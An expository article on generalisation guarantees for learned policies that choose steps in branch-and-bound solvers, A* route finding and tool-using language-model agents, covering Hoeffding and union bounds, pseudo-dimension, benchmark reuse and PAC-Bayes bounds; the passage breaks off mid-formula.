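# Generalisation guarantees for learned policies that choose reasoning and tool-use steps

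## Learned policies, problem distributions and what a guarantee promises

A policy is a rule that picks the next step of a task from what has happened so far, and a learned policy is one fitted to data by training. Developers measure a learned policy on a finite sample of problems and then use it on new ones, so they need some reason to think that its average performance will carry over. A generalisation guarantee provides one by putting a mathematical bound on the gap between the average on the sample and the average over the whole stream of problems from which the sample came. The bound holds with a stated probability, often 95%, and only under certain premises. The central inequality dates from 1963, and it is usually harder to establish whether the premises fit a given deployment.

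### Two policies that choose steps

In an integer program, the goal is to minimise an objective over many variables under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers because, for example, they count lorries or represent whether a power station is on or off. Strang, Alès and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound*, study branch and bound, the standard exact method. The solver drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting relaxed problem, which is easy. If the relaxed problem has no solution, or its optimum is worse than the best whole-number solution found so far, the solver discards it. If the optimum has whole numbers where required, the solver records it as the new best. Otherwise, the policy picks one of the variables that should be whole but are not, and the solver splits the problem into two copies. If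 the variable's value is 2.4, for example, it must be at most 2 in one copy and at least 3 in the other. The solver repeats the process on the copies until none remain to be processed.

Branch and bound stops only once it has found an optimal solution and proved it optimal, so the policy affects how long the search takes but not whether the answer is optimal. Strang and colleagues therefore judge a policy by the number of nodes (subproblems) in the finished search tree. They look for the policy with the smallest expected tree on problems from one unknown source, such as a firm that regularly solves similar programs with slightly different inputs.

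The other example is a language model agent, which is a language model connected to a program that can execute its output. *DeepAgent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent. At each step, its policy receives the user's question and the history of its earlier actions and their results. It can then write more reasoning, search a catalogue for a suitable tool, call a tool (to run code, for instance) or compress the history into a summary. The program returns a result, which is added to the history, and the model chooses again until it finishes or reaches a step limit. A reward then scores the whole sequence. Unlike the branching policy, this policy can lead to a wrong answer.

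In both cases, a run is the whole sequence of steps and responses on one problem, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in the run.

### From problems to averages

For the solver, a problem is a list of coefficients, while an agent's problem includes both the user's request and the initial state of the environment in which its tools act. *SENTINEL* (2026), which presents a training method for tool-using agents, specifies each task this way. A request to cancel a booking is a different problem when the database holds no such booking.

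Let D be the problem distribution, that is, the probabilities with which problems of each kind arrive, and let c(π, x) be the cost of policy π's run on problem x, a number between 0 and some ceiling H. For the agent the cost can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. For the solver it is the size of the tree, with H the size at which the operator cuts the search off. There are then two averages to compare:

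C(π) = the mean of c(π, x) when x comes from D (the expected cost)

Ĉ(π) = [c(π, x₁) + … + c(π, xₙ)] / n (the empirical average on n sampled problems)

We can compute Ĉ(π) from the sample, but not C(π), because D is unknown. Work on agents mostly states the same objective with the sign reversed, as a reward to maximise. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), for example, gives each complete run a single reward based on whether the final answer matches the reference, and maximises the expected reward over questions.

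For a public benchmark, D is partly hypothetical, because people wrote or collected the questions rather than drawing them at random. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explicitly assumes that a test's questions are a random draw from an unseen, infinite super-population, and all the error bars in that paper depend on this assumption.

Theoretical computer science mostly compares algorithms by their worst case, which deliberately ignores where the inputs come from. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, proposed treating the choice of an algorithm as a learning problem. Their model consists of a computational problem, an unknown distribution over its instances, a set of candidate algorithms and a cost between 0 and H. The learner sees independent samples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output an algorithm whose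 expected cost is within ε of the best in the set. One motivating example was the 2016 US broadcast spectrum auction, which ordered television stations by a greedy rule that its designers had justified through trial and error on synthetic instances. *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (Balcan, 2020) surveys the theory that grew out of the model. In this model, a branching policy or an agent is also an algorithm with a cost on each instance.

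### One fixed policy, and the best of a million

Suppose that developers fix a policy before anyone looks at the test problems, and that every cost lies between 0 and 1. The n costs are then independent random numbers with the same mean, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray from it. In the form that Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives, the probability that Ĉ(π) and C(π) differ by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

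ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 problems and 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69 and ε is about 0.043. An agent that fails on 20% of the test problems therefore has a 95% confidence interval of 15.7% to 24.3% for its expected failure rate. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so reducing it to one percentage point takes about 18,400 problems. The 95% means that if the sampling were repeated many times, at least 95% of the samples would give an interval containing the expected failure rate.

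The usual error bar of 1.96 standard errors, which Miller recommends for tests with many questions, would be narrower here, at about 2.5 points, but it relies on a large-sample approximation. Hoeffding's bound is wider because it holds for every n and for any distribution of costs within the range.

The proof relies on independence. Seldin's derivation takes the exponential of the summed deviations, which turns the sum into a product, and then replaces the expectation of the product with the product of the expectations. That replacement is valid in general only if the terms are independent. Without independence, the conclusion can fail. For example, if all 1,000 test problems are copies of one problem, a deterministic policy scores either 0% or 100%, however large n is.

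Training upsets the supposition that the policy came before the data. Developers try many policies on a sample and keep the one with the lowest average, which may owe its place partly to luck. The remedy is to demand accuracy for every policy in the class at once. If the class holds N policies, the probability that at least one of the N averages strays by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and it gives

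ε = √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

For the best of a million policies on the same 1,000 problems, the margin widens from 4.3 points to about 9.4. The margin depends on the class size only through its logarithm, a term that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes as the penalty for searching over the class. The penalty is modest at this scale, since about 4,750 problems bring the margin for a million policies back to 4.3 points. Gupta and Roughgarden mention CPLEX, a commercial solver whose manual describes 135 parameters. If each were a plain on/off switch, the class would contain 2¹³⁵ policies, and the margin for every one of them would still be about 22 points with 1,000 problems and 7 with 10,000.

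The same calculation gives a useless guarantee for a large neural network. With a billion 16-bit weights, the margin is more than 2,000 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. If the parameters are continuous, the class is infinite, and ln N must be replaced by another measure of how varied its cost functions are, such as the pseudo-dimension used for tuned solvers. The margin keeps the same general form, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives as the square root of complexity over n, with different measures of complexity in different theorems.

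The bound covers the whole class at once, so it holds however the developers searched, whether with an optimiser or by hand, as Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2021) stress in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* It also limits the loss from picking the wrong policy. Let π̂ be the policy with the lowest sample average and π* the one with the lowest expected cost, C(π*). Then C(π̂) is at most the sample average of π̂ plus ε. That average is no higher than the sample average of π*, which is at most C(π*) + ε. So C(π̂) is at most C(π*) + 2ε, where 2ε is just under 19 points in the example with a million policies.

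In practice, selecting the top scorer tends to inflate its score by less than the union bound allows. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, when it had 173 entries and two of them shared the lead at 79.2%. They repeatedly resampled the tasks and reranked the entries, and estimated that selection had inflated the leading score by 0.9 points. The union bound for 173 policies on 500 problems gives a margin of 9.4 points. The two figures are not quite comparable, because 0.9 estimates an average inflation, while 9.4 is a limit that should hold for all entries together in 95 samples out of 100. Correlation also reduces the inflation, because entries that succeed and fail on the same tasks have less chance of being lucky independently. Still, the estimated inflation is larger than the median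 increase in the top score during 2025, which was 0.8 points.

### The whole problem as the unit of sampling

The steps of a run depend on one another. A poor split near the root of a search tree can enlarge everything beneath it, and an agent that misreads a program's output at step 3 may base steps 4 to 40 on the mistake. T still doesn't appear in the formulas above, because they treat each run as a single cost that already includes the effects of any dependence between its steps. The n costs, one per problem, are independent if the problems are. The remaining guarantees for whole runs all rely on this.

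To handle randomness within a run, Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, draw all the random numbers the run could use before it starts. A "scenario" is a starting state followed by this list of numbers. Each step uses the next number, so the run becomes a deterministic function of the policy and the scenario. Independent scenarios then give independent costs for any fixed policy, and the same scenarios can be used to evaluate every policy in the class. For policies that choose between two actions, Ng and Jordan show that the number of scenarios needed depends on how varied the policy class is and grows polynomially with the horizon. It does not depend on the size of the state space or the complexity of the dynamics.

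Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do the same for language models. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or fragment of one) and picks one at random, with probabilities set by the scores. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each scaled score and picking the token with the largest result gives exactly the same probabilities. The noise does not depend on the model's weights, so the text is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the policy. If tools respond deterministically, as a code runner with fixed tests does, the same argument applies to runs with many tool calls. If tools respond at random, their noise becomes another input to the function, provided that their responses can also be written as a fixed function of their inputs and noise that does not depend on the model's weights.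 Zhu and colleagues do not cover live tool services or environments that change between training and deployment.

The n in Hoeffding's formula should be the number of test problems, not the number of decisions or runs. A test of 1,000 problems with 40 steps each contains 40,000 decisions, but setting n = 40,000 would shrink the margin from 4.3 points to 0.7 without justification. Bounds on the errors of individual steps do exist, but they need a further argument about how those errors add up over a run. Similarly, ten runs on each of 1,000 problems do not count as 10,000 problems. Miller divides the variance of a test score into a part that comes from which questions the sample contains and a part that comes from chance in the answers, and repeated runs reduce only the second part. If answers are either right or wrong and the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions,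 even unlimited repetition would remove only two-thirds of the variance.

A test also gives less information than its size suggests when its problems are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller calculated a model's standard error on it as 1.34 with allowance for this grouping and 0.44 without. At that ratio, the test is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The effect varies a lot between tests. On RACE-H, another reading test, allowing for the grouping raised the standard error by only a tenth.

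### The premises

The argument so far needs all of the following.

- The sampled problems are independent draws from the distribution that the policy will meet in deployment. A sample from somewhere else yields a perfectly sound bound about somewhere else.
- Tools and environment respond in deployment as they did in the test. If they change, the same policy has different costs on the same problems. Li and colleagues' trained agent completed 89% of the tasks in TMDB, a film-database benchmark, when it received the right tools, and 55% when it had to find them in a large collection. They also trained it on simulated tool responses, and a bound from simulated runs concerns success with the simulator.
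- The cost has a ceiling, H, and the margin grows in proportion to it. For a solver that gives up at 100,000 nodes, 1,000 problems fix the expected tree size to within about 4,300 nodes, which is no help if a typical tree has 500.
- The policy class is limited, and the developers settle on it before they see the data.
- Nobody uses the test problems to choose a policy unless the bound accounts for the choice, as the union bound does.

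The last premise is easy to break without noticing. Seldin describes a developer who tests one method on a properly reserved test set, dislikes the result, tries a neural network instead and keeps it because its test score is better. The test set has now influenced the selection, so the network's score on it is biased. The developer can fix this by testing the network on fresh problems. A union bound over everything the developer might have tried also works, but the possibilities are hard to list when each attempt depends on the result of the previous one.

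The same mistake happens faster when tuning is automated. Programs that search for better prompts score each candidate on benchmark items. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that the winning prompt's score on those items may not match the tuned system's score on new ones. Their procedure freezes a shortlist when the search ends and evaluates it on a separate pool of problems. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark, this correction could change whether a tuned prompt was judged better than the default.

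It is less clear how much damage reuse does in practice. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that answering a series of questions accurately can take substantially more data when each question depends on earlier answers. It also cites a study of more than a hundred Kaggle machine learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting, and fresh versions of image benchmarks on which absolute accuracy changed but relative progress largely held. One explanation is that competitors respond mainly to new records, so most submissions reveal little about the test set. These findings are reassuring for anyone comparing policies, but less so for a generalisation guarantee, which concerns the level of a policy's cost, because absolute accuracy did change on the image benchmarks.

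### A statement about an average

When every premise holds, the guarantee is that C(π) lies close to Ĉ(π). This does not imply that C(π) is low, since a policy that fails nine times in ten gets the same Hoeffding margin as one that fails once in ten. The guarantee also does not apply to any particular problem or kind of problem. Suppose 2% of the requests to an agent involve an unfamiliar calendar and the agent fails on all of them. These failures add two percentage points to its expected failure rate, well inside the 4.3-point margin, but the users who send those requests have a failure rate of 100% on them.

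The average also depends on which outcomes the cost function distinguishes. If it assigns 1 to every failure, a run where the agent deletes the user's files counts the same as one where it returns a blank page.

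## Guarantees for tuned search algorithms

Balcan, Dick and colleagues proved the first generalisation guarantees for tuned tree search in *Learning to Branch* (2018). Their policies choose which variable a solver splits on at each step of branch and bound. In the simplest case, the policies differ only in one weight between 0 and 1. These infinitely many policies build only finitely many different search trees on any one problem, and the proof relies on counting them. Later guarantees for cutting planes, route finding and policies with many parameters use similar counts.

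### A branching rule with one weight

The paper illustrates the search with a small packing problem. Seven items have values 40, 60, 10, 10, 3, 20 and 60 and weights 40, 50, 30, 10, 10, 40 and 30, and the task is to find the most valuable selection that weighs at most 100. Each item has a variable that is 1 if the item is selected and 0 otherwise.

1. It allows fractions of items and solves the relaxed problem. Items 2 and 7 plus half of item 1 are worth 140, so no selection of whole items can be worth more than 140.
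2. Item 1 is fractional, so the solver splits on it. The relaxed value is 136 with item 1 in the selection and 135 with it out.
3. The solver explores the 136 branch first. Item 2 is fractional there, and splitting on it gives two subproblems with a relaxed value of 120 each.
4. The 135 branch now looks better. Item 6 is fractional there, and the relaxed value is 116 with item 6 in and about 133.3 with it out.
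5. In the 133.3 branch item 3 is fractional. Leaving it out gives items 2, 4, 5 and 7, which are all whole and worth 133.
6. Every remaining subproblem has a relaxed value of 120 or less, so nothing can beat 133, and the solver stops.

The finished tree has nine nodes, compared with 128 possible selections. The solver never has to choose between variables in this example, because a relaxation with a single constraint has an optimum with at most one fractional variable. When a problem has many constraints, many variables can be fractional, and the solver needs a rule for choosing among them.

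Solvers usually give each candidate a score and split on the highest. One common score looks at how far the relaxed value drops in each of the two copies. For item 1 at the root, the drops are 4 (from 140 to 136) and 5 (from 140 to 135). An optimistic rule goes by the larger drop and a pessimistic one by the smaller, and a weight μ mixes the two:

score = μ × (smaller drop) + (1 − μ) × (larger drop)

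Published recommendations for μ range from 1/2 to 1. When Balcan and colleagues wrote their paper, the open-source solver SCIP used 5/6 for every problem, because that value had done best in a comparison of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1. They proposed learning μ from a sample of the problems that the solver will face.

### Counting the trees

Item 1's score is 4μ + 5(1 − μ) = 5 − μ. Suppose another candidate had drops of 1 and 8, giving it a score of 8 − 7μ. The two scores are equal at μ = 1/2. The algorithm picks the other candidate when μ is below 1/2 and item 1 when μ is above it, so the choice depends only on which side of 1/2 μ falls on.

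The same holds for a problem with v variables, each of them 0 or 1. At the root there are at most v candidates, and so at most v straight lines. As μ goes from 0 to 1, the highest line changes at most v − 1 times, which divides the range into at most v intervals. All values of μ in one interval make the same first split and so produce the same two subproblems. At each of those, the scores are again straight lines in μ, and their crossings cut the interval further. The i-th level of splits involves at most 2^(i−1) nodes, so it cuts each existing interval into at most 2^(i−1) × v pieces. Each split fixes one variable for good, which limits the tree to v levels. Multiplying over the levels gives

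number of intervals ≤ 2^(v(v−1)/2) × v^v

Two values of μ in the same interval build identical trees and therefore have identical costs.

This argument requires the scores to be "path-wise", meaning that a variable's score at a node depends only on the path from the root to that node. The drops in relaxed value meet this condition, but the decision to discard a node does not, because it depends on the best solution found so far, which may lie anywhere in the tree. Balcan and colleagues therefore analyse an imaginary solver that never discards a node for having a poor relaxed value. They count the imaginary solver's trees, then show that the real solver's tree is always part of the imaginary one and that the real solver also behaves identically throughout each interval.

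The pseudo-dimension turns this count into a guarantee. Take m problems and give each one a threshold, such as 500 nodes. Every policy then produces a pattern of m yes-or-no answers, according to which problems it solves within their thresholds. The class shatters the m problems if, for some choice of thresholds, its policies produce all 2^m patterns. The pseudo-dimension, P, is the largest number of problems that the class can shatter. A class with a large P can fit accidental features of a sample, so a low average on the sample is weak evidence about new problems. A classical theorem by Pollard makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between sample average and expected cost is, for every policy in the class at once, at most a constant times

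H √( (P + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where H is the ceiling on the cost and n is the number of sampled problems. P has taken the place of ln N in the union bound. The two are related, since N policies can produce at most N patterns, and so a finite class has a pseudo-dimension of at most log₂ N.

Suppose the branching policies shatter m problems. The crossing points of all m problems divide the range of μ into at most m × 2^(v(v−1)/2) × v^v + 1 intervals, and each interval produces only one pattern. Shattering requires all 2^m patterns to occur, so 2^m cannot exceed this bound.

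For v = 10, a single problem can have up to 2⁴⁵ × 10¹⁰ intervals, or about 3.5 × 10²³, but the pseudo-dimension is at most 84. The inequality 2ᵐ ≤ m × 3.5 × 10²³ holds for m = 84, where the left side is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ and the right side about 3.0 × 10²⁵. It fails for m = 85, where the left side doubles to 3.9 × 10²⁵ and the right side barely changes. The bound scales with the logarithm of the number of intervals, which grows roughly as v², so the pseudo-dimension is O(v²), meaning at most a constant multiple of v².

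Balcan and colleagues call the resulting sample size surprisingly small, which is fair given how erratic the algorithm is, but it is still large in practice. For v = 100, the same inequality allows a pseudo-dimension of about 5,600. Even if the constant in Pollard's theorem were 1, reducing the margin to a tenth of H would require about 560,000 sampled problems.

### Why a fixed grid can fail

Trying μ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on and keeping the best value can fail, because a small change in μ can make tree size jump. Balcan and colleagues prove that for any a and b with 1/3 < a < b < 1/2, and any even v of at least 6, there are infinitely many problem distributions for which tree size stays bounded however large v becomes if μ is inside the interval (a, b). For the same distributions, any μ outside the interval gives an expected tree size that grows exponentially with v, at a rate of at least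 2^((v−9)/4) up to a constant.

Any finite grid leaves gaps between 1/3 and 1/2, so for any grid there is a distribution whose only good values lie in a gap. None of the five values in the SCIP comparison lies strictly between 1/3 and 1/2, so all five would do badly on every one of these distributions.

The construction uses an old problem by Jeroslow. Take an odd number k of variables, each 0 or 1, and require that twice their sum equals k. No solution exists, because twice a whole number is even, but branch and bound builds an exponentially large tree to prove this. Balcan and colleagues combine a three-variable version and a version with v − 3 variables into one problem with v variables. The solver can stop once it shows that either part is impossible, so it finishes quickly if it works on the small part first.

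At the root, each half has one fractional variable. Up to a common scale, the large half's variable scores 1/2 for every μ, and the small half's scores 3/4 − μ/(4μ*), where μ* is a number built into the problem's objective. The solver therefore picks the small half's variable exactly when μ < μ*, and it then stays in whichever half it started with. With 40 variables, a μ just below μ* gives a tiny tree, while a μ just above it gives one with 2¹⁸ nodes, about 262,000.

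A similar construction produces problems that are hard below their threshold and easy above it. If half the problems are easy only above a and the other half only below b, both halves are easy only for values between a and b.

A union bound over the grid remains valid on these distributions, so the sample averages are close to the expected costs, but the expected costs are enormous at every grid point. To avoid missing the good values of μ, the learning algorithm in *Learning to Branch* finds the breakpoints from the sampled problems. For each problem, it computes tree size as a step function of μ. It then averages the step functions and picks a value of μ that minimises the average.

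### The experiments of 2018

Balcan and colleagues tested the method on synthetic problems using the commercial solver CPLEX, with its cutting planes, solution-finding heuristics and preprocessing switched off. They generated two kinds of combinatorial auction, in which buyers bid on bundles of goods, as well as problems in facility location, clustering, and separating two classes of points when some labels are wrong. The best μ was close to 1 for one kind of auction, for facility location and for clustering. On the other kind of auction, a μ close to 1 gave trees three times as large as the best μ did.

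The factor of three comes from a simplified solver on problems of that time, and a full solver might be more or less sensitive. Still, a developer who had tuned μ on facility location would have had a poor policy for those auctions, even though the guarantee would have been sound for facility location.

The experiments also produced far fewer intervals than the worst-case count of 2^(v(v−1)/2) × v^v. A guarantee can take advantage of this if it uses a measure that depends on the sample, such as empirical Rademacher complexity. Each sampled problem is assigned +1 or −1 at random, and the complexity is the best correlation between these signs and any policy's costs, averaged over all possible assignments. If the policies produce only a few distinct lists of costs on the sample, none of them can match random signs very well, and the margin is small. On small clustering and classification problems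 with trees capped at 150 nodes, the resulting margins were much tighter than the worst-case ones.

### Whole-tree scores, cutting planes and longer sequences of choices

Some widely used scores are not path-wise. Pseudo-cost branching, for example, estimates a variable's effect from the results of earlier splits on it, which may be in distant parts of the tree. For mixtures of d arbitrary scores, Balcan and colleagues need a cap on tree size. When performance is measured by tree size, this cap is the ceiling H. A solver that chooses among v variables at most H times can build at most v^H trees, and the weights that lead to any given tree satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Counting the boundaries of these inequalities across all trees gives a pseudo-dimension of order dH log v + d log d.

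This bound is much worse than the path-wise bound. With v = 100, two scores and a cap of 100,000 nodes, the leading term is about 1.3 million, compared with 5,600 for path-wise scores. The cap also enters the guarantee twice, through the pseudo-dimension and as the factor H in front of the square root.

Modern solvers use branch-and-cut, which adds cutting planes to branch and bound. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra constraint that rules out some solutions of the relaxed problem but no whole-number solutions. Khalife and Lodi (2025), in *How hard is learning to cut?*, give an example with two whole-number variables, the constraints x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and 5x₁ + 9x₂ ≤ 45, and the objective of maximising 5x₁ + 8x₂. Adding a quarter of the first constraint to three-quarters of the second gives 4x₁ + 7x₂ ≤ 35.25. When x₁ and x₂ are whole numbers, so is the left side, which gives the cut 4x₁ + 7x₂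 ≤ 35. This cut removes the relaxed optimum, x₁ = 2.25 and x₂ = 3.75, and lowers the relaxed value from 41.25 to 41, closer to the true optimum of 40. But if the solver then splits on x₁ first and x₂ second, the cut makes its tree larger.

A solver can generate many cuts, and it again uses scores to choose among them. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Branch-and-Cut* (Balcan, Prasad and colleagues, 2022) covers the choice of next node, cut and split together. An earlier bound for such general searches grew in proportion to the total number of nodes. When the scores are path-wise, the new pseudo-dimension bound is polynomial in the depth of the tree, which can make it exponentially smaller than the earlier bound. Only the scores need to be path-wise, so the solver can still choose the next node by comparing scores from across the tree, for example by picking the node with the best relaxed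 value.

Cheng and Basu (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming*, go beyond trees. In their model, a procedure runs for up to M rounds. In each round it makes one or more types of decision, and each time it takes the option with the highest score. If the scores are weighted sums of fixed features, with W weights in all, the pseudo-dimension is of order

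W × M × (log ρ₁ + … + log ρ_d)

where ρ_k is the largest number of options for the k-th type of decision. This improves slightly on the earlier bound for linear scores, which had an extra term of W log W. Cheng and Basu also cover scores computed by neural networks, with a larger bound.

The number of rounds matters here, although it did not appear in the margin for one fixed policy. In a longer run, a small change in the weights has more chances to alter a choice, so the class contains more distinct behaviours. An agent that scores 1,000 tools on 20 features and makes 50 tool calls would fit the model if its tools responded deterministically. The expression above would then come to about 10,000, leaving out the constant. A guarantee would need tens of thousands of sampled tasks or more, even though the policy has only 20 adjustable numbers.

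Cheng and Basu's model assumes that each choice leads to one determined next state, and they leave random transitions to future work. Drawing all of a run's random numbers in advance, as Ng and Jordan do, may get around this limitation. Cheng and Basu also give a sample-dependent bound, which replaces the worst-case number of situations with the number that the procedure could meet on the sampled problems. This number is often much smaller because many runs end early.

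### Learned estimates for route finding

The A* algorithm looks for a short path from a start to a goal in a network of V points joined by weighted links, where a path's length is the sum of its weights. For each point it has reached but not yet explored, A* adds the length of the shortest path found to that point so far to an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. It then explores the point with the lowest total. Greedy best-first search uses the estimate alone. If the estimates never exceed the true distances, A* finds a shortest path. Estimates learned from data may break that condition, so both the time the search takes and the quality of the path can depend on the training sample.

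Sakaue and Oki (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search*, treat the V heuristic estimates, one for each point in the network, as the parameters. Greedy best-first search depends only on the order of these estimates. V points have V! possible orders, so the policies produce at most V! patterns on any sample, and the pseudo-dimension is at most log₂ V!, which is O(V log V). Sakaue and Oki also construct V − 4 networks that the class can shatter. For a network of 100 points, the pseudo-dimension therefore lies between 96 and 524 when performance is measured by path length.

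A* is harder to analyse because the order in which it explores points also depends on path costs, which vary from problem to problem. A point can have up to (V − 1)! different path costs, and the resulting bound is O(V² log V). The bound falls to O(V log V) if the link weights are whole numbers of moderate size, as in many games where every move has weight 1. Sakaue and Oki left open whether the general bound could also be lowered.

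They partly avoided this difficulty for one important cost, the extra length of the path that A* returns. Estimates are consistent if they fall by no more than the link's weight along every link, and any excess is a violation. By an earlier theorem, the extra length is at most the sum of the violations along an optimal path. This sum is a much simpler function of the estimates than the extra length, and its pseudo-dimension is O(V log V). A developer can therefore minimise the violations on the sample and get a limit on the expected extra length from fewer sample problems. The limit may be loose, since violations do not always make A* return a longer path.

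These results assume a fixed set of points and a fixed goal, with only the links, their weights and the start varying. The estimates form a table with one entry per point, so the theorems do not cover a learned function that reads the features of an unfamiliar network.

### The common structure and the tightest bounds

Each of these proofs works by fixing a problem and tracking how its cost changes with the parameters. In their 2021 paper on how much data is sufficient, Balcan and colleagues turned this approach into a general theorem. The theorem applies when a limited number of boundaries divide the parameter space into regions and the cost is a simple function of the parameters within each region. If a policy class has d parameters, and every problem has at most k linear boundaries with a constant or linear cost between them, the pseudo-dimension is O(d ln(dk)). The branching result is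 a special case in which d is 1 and k is at most about 2^(v(v−1)/2) × v^v, whose logarithm is of order v².

The theorem requires no smoothness across the boundaries, so it applies to search algorithms. It also covers methods for aligning DNA sequences, predicting RNA folding and running certain kinds of vote. The general theorem's bound can be improved by at most logarithmic factors, because the paper gives examples, including an alignment algorithm, whose pseudo-dimension nearly reaches it.

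Sometimes a parameter affects the cost only through another optimisation. In ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear model, the developer sets a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty affects the error on validation data only by changing which coefficients minimise the penalised error on the training data. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, analyse p such parameters acting on an inner problem with d variables. In their basic case, a single objective serves for both training and evaluation. It consists of K polynomial pieces of degree at most g, separated by B boundaries that are polynomials of the same degree or less. The pseudo-dimension is then of order

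p log K + pd log(B + d) + pd log g

An earlier bound had p² in its degree term. Every term in the new bound is proportional to p, so doubling the number of tuned parameters roughly doubles the number of problems needed. Matching lower bounds show that the dependence on K and g cannot be improved, and that the dependence on B is nearly the best possible. The result covers tuning in general and does not give a tighter bound for tree search.

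If a class of policies has a large pseudo-dimension, the sample average may be misleading for some policy in the class, but a learning method might avoid such policies and so not need many problems. Khalife and Lodi prove lower bounds for learned cut selection that apply to every learning method. They show that learning to select cuts takes at least as many samples, up to constants, as learning an arbitrary target function with the same class. For a neural network with L layers and W weights, where W is large compared with the size of the integer program, coming within ε of the best policy in the class takes at least of order WL log(W/L)/ε problems. The best upper bound is of order WL/ε², apart from logarithms, so the gap is a factor of about 1/ε, or 20 when ε is 0.05. The lower bounds concern the worst distribution, so a firm whose problems all resemble one another may need far fewer.

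### Accurate estimates of poor policies

None of these theorems implies that the class contains a good policy. To test a learned cut selector, Khalife and Lodi generated 1,000 small set cover problems and 1,000 small facility location problems, and trained graph neural networks to score the candidate cuts. Each selector chose one cut, and the solver then finished the problem. The table gives the average tree size on 250 test problems of each type.

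| How the solver chose the cut | Set cover | Facility location |
|---|---|---|
| Best available cut, known by trying them all | 4.95 | 86.31 |
| Network trained on tree size | 8.27 | 128.85 |
| Network trained on the improvement in relaxed value | 8.65 | 134.61 |
| Standard rule (cut most parallel to the objective) | 8.29 | 144.09 |
| Random choice | 9.71 | 152.46 |

On facility location, the network trained on tree size produced trees 11% smaller than the standard rule did. On set cover, the two were practically equal. The network's trees were still far larger than those from the best available cut, by 49% on facility location and 67% on set cover. This shortfall could have several causes. Networks of that design may be unable to recognise the best cut. Training may have missed a better network, which is plausible because it matched the cuts' scores and did not minimise tree size directly.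 Or the network may have done worse on new problems than on its training problems, which is the only one of these causes that a generalisation guarantee limits.

Computing a cut's improvement in relaxed value takes one quick calculation, whereas computing tree size requires solving the whole problem. The networks trained on relaxed-value improvement did only slightly worse here, so it was a reasonable substitute for tree size on these problems. But a guarantee for relaxed-value improvement would not extend to tree size, and the cut 4x₁ + 7x₂ ≤ 35 improves the relaxed value while making the tree larger.

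Developers can partly protect themselves by including a trusted algorithm, such as the solver's default rule, in the class. Balcan and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that adding one algorithm, however different from the rest, leaves their sample complexity bounds unchanged. If the developer then picks the policy with the lowest average tree size on the sample, its expected tree size exceeds the default's by at most twice the margin. With the worst-case margins above, the tree could still be much larger than the default's.

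## Guarantees when the policy is a large neural network

The number of sampled problems the union bound requires depends on how many candidate policies the developers use the sample to choose among, even when the network's size stays the same. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 2^(112 billion) possible settings. If training may choose any of them, the bound requires about 1.6 × 10¹³ problems for a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the developers instead keep the weights fixed and use the sample only to pick the best of 64 prompts, all written beforehand, the bound requires about 1,600 problems for the same margin and confidence.

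### Description length

Solved for the number of problems, the union bound is

n = (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2ε²

Specifying which of N policies the developers chose takes log₂ N bits. A 5-point margin at 95% confidence requires about 740 problems if the policy is fixed in advance, plus about 139 more for each bit needed to specify the choice.

| What the developers choose using the sample | Bits | Problems needed |
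|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 740 |
| One of 64 prompts | 6 | 1,600 |
| Which 5 of 10,000 tools to offer the agent | 60 | 9,000 |
| Any 100-token prompt (vocabulary of 50,000) | 1,561 | 217,000 |
| A million 16-bit weights added to a frozen model | 16 million | 2.2 billion |
| All 7 billion weights | 112 billion | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

The pretrained weights add no bits in the first five rows, but only if the sampled problems were not used in pretraining. Any other setting that the developers tune on the sample, such as the sampling temperature or the step limit, adds bits.

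Policies can have codes of different lengths. Before seeing the sample, the developers can give each policy π a probability P(π), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. They allow a failure probability of δP(π) for π instead of an equal share, and ln(1/P(π)) replaces ln N in its margin. If another language model supplies the probabilities, a fluent 100-token prompt might take 3 bits per token, or 300 bits. The guarantee for that prompt would then require about 42,000 problems instead of 217,000, though a prompt of 100 random tokens would require more than 217,000.

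### PAC-Bayes bounds

Writing out every weight exactly is wasteful if the network works equally well with slightly different weights. PAC-Bayes bounds take advantage of this by treating the result of training as a probability distribution over policies, Q, called the posterior. The developers must fix another distribution, the prior P, before they see the sample. Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, give a standard version, which goes back to McAllester in 1998. For costs between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of a policy drawn from Q exceeds its sample average, on average over Q, by at most

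√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / 2n )

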